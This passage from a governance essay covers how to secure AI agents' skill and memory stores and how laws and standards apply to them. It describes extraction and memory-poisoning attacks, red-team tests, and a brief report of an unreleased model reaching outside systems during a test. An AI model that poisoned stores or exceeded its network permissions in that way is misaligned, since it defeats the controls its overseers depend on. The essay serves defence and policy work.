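The argument applies well to a single skill such as the duplicate-charge rule, which any clerk could remember. It applies less well to a large store that an agent has built. Ten thousand entries of half a kilobyte each come to roughly 830,000 words, which would take about 93 hours to read aloud, and perhaps no employee has ever read them all. Someone could leak such a store by copying the file, but could hardly pass it on in conversation. In that respect it is more like model weights than an insight, even though it would fit on any memory stick.

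Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not accept that the problem is hopeless either. They call it "not intractable" and note that the basic measures cost little and follow practices that good companies already have. Protection can also be worth paying for without lasting forever. Let L₀ be the time until a store leaks without protection, L₁ the time with protection, and R the time until someone else could rebuild it. Then

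time gained = min(L₁, R) − min(L₀, R)

Suppose a store would leak after 3 months without protection and after 24 with it, and that others need 12 months to build their own. Protection then extends the owner's lead by 9 months, from 3 to 12. Keeping the store secret for 60 months instead of 24 would waste money, because others would have their own after 12. If others needed only 2 months, protection would gain nothing. Protection therefore tends to gain more for stores whose lessons come from slow or expensive feedback, because others take longer to build their own.

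The value of a nine-month delay depends on how defenders use the time. Knowledge of software flaws goes out of date as people fix the flaws, but the chemistry of a dangerous substance doesn't change. For such substances, the delay only postpones the harm unless governments use it to control the materials or prepare a response.

No organisation can protect everything at the highest level. For know-how that the most capable states badly want, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a regime with no remote work, restricted travel and on-site living quarters. The experts agreed that these measures are costly, and disagreed mainly about whether the benefits justify them. The researchers leave each organisation to decide what needs this protection, and accept that it may reasonably guard its weights more closely than its know-how, or publish some insights. The case for secrecy is strongest when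 only a few dangerous stores are kept secret and the other skills stay open to inspection.

### Stores that could be guarded like weights

A store can be secured as tightly as model weights if it can stay in one place, few people need to read it, and strangers never use the agents that load it. Replay buffers come closest to meeting these conditions. Only the training program uses them, and it already runs where the weights are, so a company could keep both behind the same barriers. The hard part is probably moving the buffer there without leaving copies on the servers that collected the logs. Weight forks can be protected like any other weights, but a company with hundreds of them has to defend each place where one is kept.

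The stores of agents that work only inside one organisation are the next best candidates. An AI developer might use such agents to search for flaws in its own software, or a government laboratory might use them to plan experiments. Their memories could be among the most dangerous, and their work doesn't require public access. But these stores will not get the strictest protection automatically. *Security Architecture*, for instance, places research experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves for weights, so the agents' notes may end up outside them too.

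Skills stored on customers' machines, in public libraries or in pools that many companies write to cannot realistically meet the standard. If one of these skills would be dangerous in the wrong hands, its owner has to move it to a server or stop distributing it.

A company that claims to hold a store as securely as its weights could support the claim with four tests:

1. Give a hired team of attackers a customer's account, then an employee's password, then control of one agent. At each stage, measure how much the stolen material improves another agent, not just how much text the team obtained.
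2. Put a harmless marked entry in the store, wait a few months, and search every backup, log, summary and laptop for copies.
3. Withdraw an entry and measure how long it takes until no agent acts on it.
4. Have the attackers plant a harmless false entry through ordinary use, and measure how long the company takes to find it and everything that came from it.

If 300 independent attempts at theft all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 1%, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often. The company should also compare the agent's success rate on its tasks before and after introducing the restrictions, since they could remove most of the improvement the store provided.

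## Which laws and security standards cover these stores

Suppose an agent has spent two years testing companies' networks for weaknesses, and a thief copies its skills folder, its memory database and an adapter trained on its logs. The rules written for AI developers mostly protect model weights, so they might cover the adapter, but none mentions an agent's skills or memory. Older export and trade secret laws are broad enough to cover all three, but only under conditions that many stores will not meet.

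The verdicts in this table are readings of the rules, and a court or regulator could read them differently.

| Rule | Copied skill folder | Copied memory database | Copied adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft standard | Could cover it | Could cover it | Covers it if the owner counts it as part of a protected model |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google policies | Miss it | Miss it | Could cover it |
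| EU code of practice, security chapter | Misses it | Misses it | Could cover it |
| California's frontier AI act | Misses it | Misses it | Could cover it |
| Export controls | Could cover it, depending on its subject | Could cover some entries | Could cover it, depending on its purpose |
| Trade-secret law | Covers it if the owner kept it secret | Covers it if the owner kept it secret | Covers it if the owner kept it secret |
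| EU data-protection law | Misses it | Covers personal data only | Usually misses it |

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 standard is a voluntary draft for developers who want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Thiergart and colleagues list the assets it protects: "covered models", which each organisation designates by their capabilities; the models' inputs and outputs; and "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities".

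A skill for running AI experiments probably fits that last phrase. A skill for breaking into networks is a harder case, because it improves what an existing model can do without helping anyone train a better one. The memory database fits the list more easily. Its logs and lessons are outputs of the model, which the standard protects because others could use them to "distill or reverse engineer" the model. When the agent reads them back, they become inputs, which the standard protects against poisoning. An adapter for a covered model would at least begin inside the enclaves that hold the model's weights, because fine-tuning happens there. An adapter for a published model would be covered only if its owner designated the combination as a covered model.

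Being on the list doesn't give an item the same protection as the weights. The enclaves are only for systems that work directly with covered models. Other secrets belong in a "Red Zone", a shielded area with interlocking doors and no wireless devices, where two cleared people must be present at all times. The whole network is cut off from the outside, so an agent that serves customers could not use a store kept there.

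The standard is more useful against poisoning. It requires organisations to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. This includes prompts, code and configuration files that a model might read, so a skill downloaded from a marketplace would have to be screened too. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

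### Company policies and the laws modelled on them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review. When explaining version 3, Anthropic gave "the theft of model weights" as an example of what its safeguards address. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets its security levels with the theft of weights in mind.

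OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties security to what a model can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, security controls start when a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, in cyber operations or in self-improvement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version and that, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. Measures like these protect any skills and logs on the same machines, whether or not a policy mentions them.

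The laws have a similar focus, perhaps because they grew out of these policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code.

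The EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its security chapter commits developers to protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The detailed measures are about unreleased model parameters, which developers should encrypt and track by recording every location where they are stored. A regulator could reasonably apply these measures to an adapter, since it is a file of parameters, but skills and memories are not parameters. The introductory text of the AI Act also mentions securing "algorithms, servers, and data sets" along with weights. This might help a regulator argue that a replay buffer is covered, but the introductory text guides interpretation and creates no duties.

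When developers assess risk under the code, they are supposed to test a model with the kinds of tools and supporting software that its users, or people misusing it, could be expected to have. A skill library could therefore help push a model over a danger threshold. The developer would then have to guard the weights closely, but the code would still allow it to keep the library on a shared drive.

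A developer also need not apply the security commitment to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is sensible for general ability but fits stores badly, because an adapter or a store may make a mediocre model unusually good at one dangerous task, and a comparison of general ability could miss this.

### Export controls

Export controls depend on what information is for, so they can cover files that AI rules don't. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, says that an AI model, an algorithm or training data may count as either software or technology. The controls cover software that is on a control list or was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and it can take the form of "manuals and instructions", which is a fair description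 of a skill. The controls cover such information only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach its controlled performance.

So a skill for manufacturing a controlled radar part could need a licence, unlike the duplicate-charge skill. Skills for network intrusion are a less clear case. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 states coordinate their control lists, already covers certain software for generating or delivering "intrusion software" and technology for developing it, with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents. A skill folder with attack scripts might therefore be covered. The "required" test is harder to apply to a memory database of ten thousand short lessons than to a blueprint, because perhaps none of the lessons is necessary alone. For an adapter, SIPRI's approach would be to look at how its makers chose and labelled the training data, which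 shows what they meant the adapter to do.

Even unlisted files need a licence if they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law covers controlled information whether an engineer or a model produces it, so it makes no difference if an agent wrote the file. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in arms-export rules, asked plain questions of models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so the test does not show that the information was correct.

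Both main sets of US export rules exclude information that is already public, so they don't cover most skills in open repositories. However, the rules for defence articles recognise fewer ways of publishing than the rules for dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. A private store doesn't count as public just because an agent compiled it from public sources. Just Security points out that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody had published, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. By the same reasoning, the rules could cover an agent's accumulated lessons.

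For a time, the United States controlled exports of some model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any fine-tuning, but not necessarily the code around them. It also exempted a closed model built on published weights if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a company could train a 31-billion-weight model on about 54 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵ operations. No adapter trained on a firm's own logs would come close, so the rule would not have covered adapters for published models.

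The Commerce Department never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The replacement, which Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) dates to November 19, restricts computing power by requiring licences for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. An Nvidia H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. Twenty H100s would have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3, a published model, so a thief who wanted to run it with stolen skills would need under 3% of the computing power that triggers the rule.

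The government can act faster through export controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as new in controlling the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, and in treating remote access as an export. Three earlier advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside the rules. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department ended the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that Mythos was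 still limited to approved US institutions.

A letter like this could name a skill library. Most unpublished American software and technology falls under the dual-use rules even when it needs no licence, and the department can privately tell an owner that a licence is now required. If remote access counts as an export, the letter could also stop foreign customers from using an agent that draws on the library. That reading can be challenged, and one of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

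Export controls mainly make owners more careful, since foreign intruders ignore licensing rules. They are also hard to enforce for small files. SIPRI notes that authorities rarely see software transfers and have to rely on audits and digital forensics.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law fits all three files best. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers procedures, programs, codes and compilations, and EU law is similar. The owner has to show that the information has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Access limits, logging and confidentiality agreements help prove the second point. The owner may struggle to prove it if the agent reveals its skill file to any customer who asks.

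A skill shipped to every customer can fail this test. It may still be a secret if 200 banks each sign a contract to keep it confidential, but it probably isn't if anyone can buy a subscription and open the folder without any duty of confidentiality. Software companies have long shipped programs in a form that only machines can easily read, whereas a skill is plain text that people can read too.

A memory database may qualify as a secret compilation even when its individual entries are not secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), defendants had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website that gave individual quotes to anyone. A US appeals court held that the public availability of each quote did not settle the matter, since taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database. Someone who copies a memory store through thousands of ordinary queries might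 face the same argument.

Trade secret law allows people to work out a secret from a product they obtained honestly. A customer who rebuilt an agent's skills by watching it work, as in the experiments by Lyu, Wu and colleagues, would have a decent defence unless the terms of service forbade doing so.

None of this is designed to stop dangerous capability from spreading. The law protects commercial value, so a hazardous store that gives nobody a business advantage might not qualify for protection. An owner also has to find the thief and sue, and by then copies may be anywhere.

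### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Many AI rules assume that a developer finishes a model, tests it and then releases it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that this assumption fails if models learn from use. The EU and California decide which models need oversight partly by the computing power used to train them, but this becomes an increasingly poor guide to a model's abilities once customers can add new ones. Tests before release also become less informative, because a model might pass a biology evaluation and then learn new skills in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory without anybody intending it.

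The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation becomes less reliable over time as the system keeps learning. Its example is a coding assistant that learns to refuse less often because users who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have good reasons. The paper proposes limiting how far a model may drift before it is tested again, logging what it has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, and certifying it continuously.

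The Oxford initiative expressly leaves memory and document search out of this, on the grounds that the weights stay fixed and someone can delete a harmful document. The distinction matters for repair. It doesn't rescue the evaluation, however. In the simulated bank, memory more than tripled Mistral Large's success rate by the fourth round with no change to its weights, and an agent could presumably improve at a harmful task in the same way. A rule that limits drift in the weights would register nothing. It would be better to test again whenever

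C(m, h, u, s today) − C(m, h, u, s when tested) > δ

on a set of dangerous tasks, where m, h and u are also today's and the tested versions, and δ is the rise that the regulator will tolerate. This catches changes in weights, stores, harness and tools alike. It needs a lot of tasks, though. If an agent passes about half of 100 tasks, two runs can differ by nearly 14 points through chance, so a limit of five points would set off constant false alarms. The evaluators would also have to stop the agent from saving lessons during the test, or it would learn the test.

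Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections to a check before every release, and opposes locking in a regime now. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, about 440 versions would pass between quarterly inspections, but most would hardly differ, and nobody could evaluate each one properly. There is also a good argument for waiting. The Diffusion Rule, which set detailed thresholds, lasted less than two years. Wilf-Townsend and the Oxford initiative both regard continual learning in leading models as a future problem, and the form it takes will determine which rules make sense.

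The case for acting now holds even if that forecast is wrong, because agents already change through their stores, and Keeta and Cursor have deployed models that learn from use. Some measures make sense whichever kind of learning prevails, such as keeping a record of what agents learned, which a developer cannot reconstruct after an accident. Thiergart and colleagues add that secure buildings and hardware take years to prepare, so an organisation that waits until the danger is obvious will be late.

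Having no regime also has drawbacks. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private, one-off orders. The June letter was a very blunt form of regulation. It seems reasonable to require update logs and periodic tests of whole agents soon, but to wait for evidence before setting thresholds. Even these requirements are likely to meet resistance, because monitoring each customer's version of an agent means looking at the customer's work, and Wilf-Townsend warns about the loss of privacy.

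### When the customer holds the store

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The insurance agent caused the harm but is the least able to notice or prevent it. A network-testing firm that uses an outside developer's model to fill its own memory store would be in a similar position, though it probably understands its store better than the developer does.

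Current AI rules place few duties on a firm that holds one of these stores but did not develop the underlying model. Under European Commission guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Training an adapter takes far less than that, and a text store requires no training. California's duties also fall on developers of frontier models. European data-protection law, however, requires the firm to secure any personal data in the store and normally to report a breach within 72 hours. Those duties largely disappear if the firm removes the names, even though the know-how remains in the store.

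Export law is more demanding. The exporter is whoever has the authority to control sending the item. Just Security concludes that for a closed model this is normally the company that developed and deployed it. It also concludes that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the company, because civil liability doesn't depend on fault. By the same reasoning, a customer that holds the store and decides who may question the agent would probably be the exporter. A firm whose agent gave a controlled skill to a foreigner during an extraction attack could therefore be liable for an illegal export. Letting a foreign employee in the United States read the store can also count as an export. Universities and defence contractors handle this with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, logging and audits. A firm could extend such a plan to its agents' memories.

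It would probably work best to make each party responsible for what it controls. The holder would be responsible for access to the store, its copies and its backups. The developer would be responsible for the skills it supplies and for telling customers what its tests found, including how much more dangerous the agent becomes with a store. Contracts can assign most of these duties, but they work poorly when the holder is a small firm that could never pay for the harm. When a store could cause that much harm, a regulator could require the developer to keep the skills on its own servers, or require the holder to meet a security standard before receiving them.
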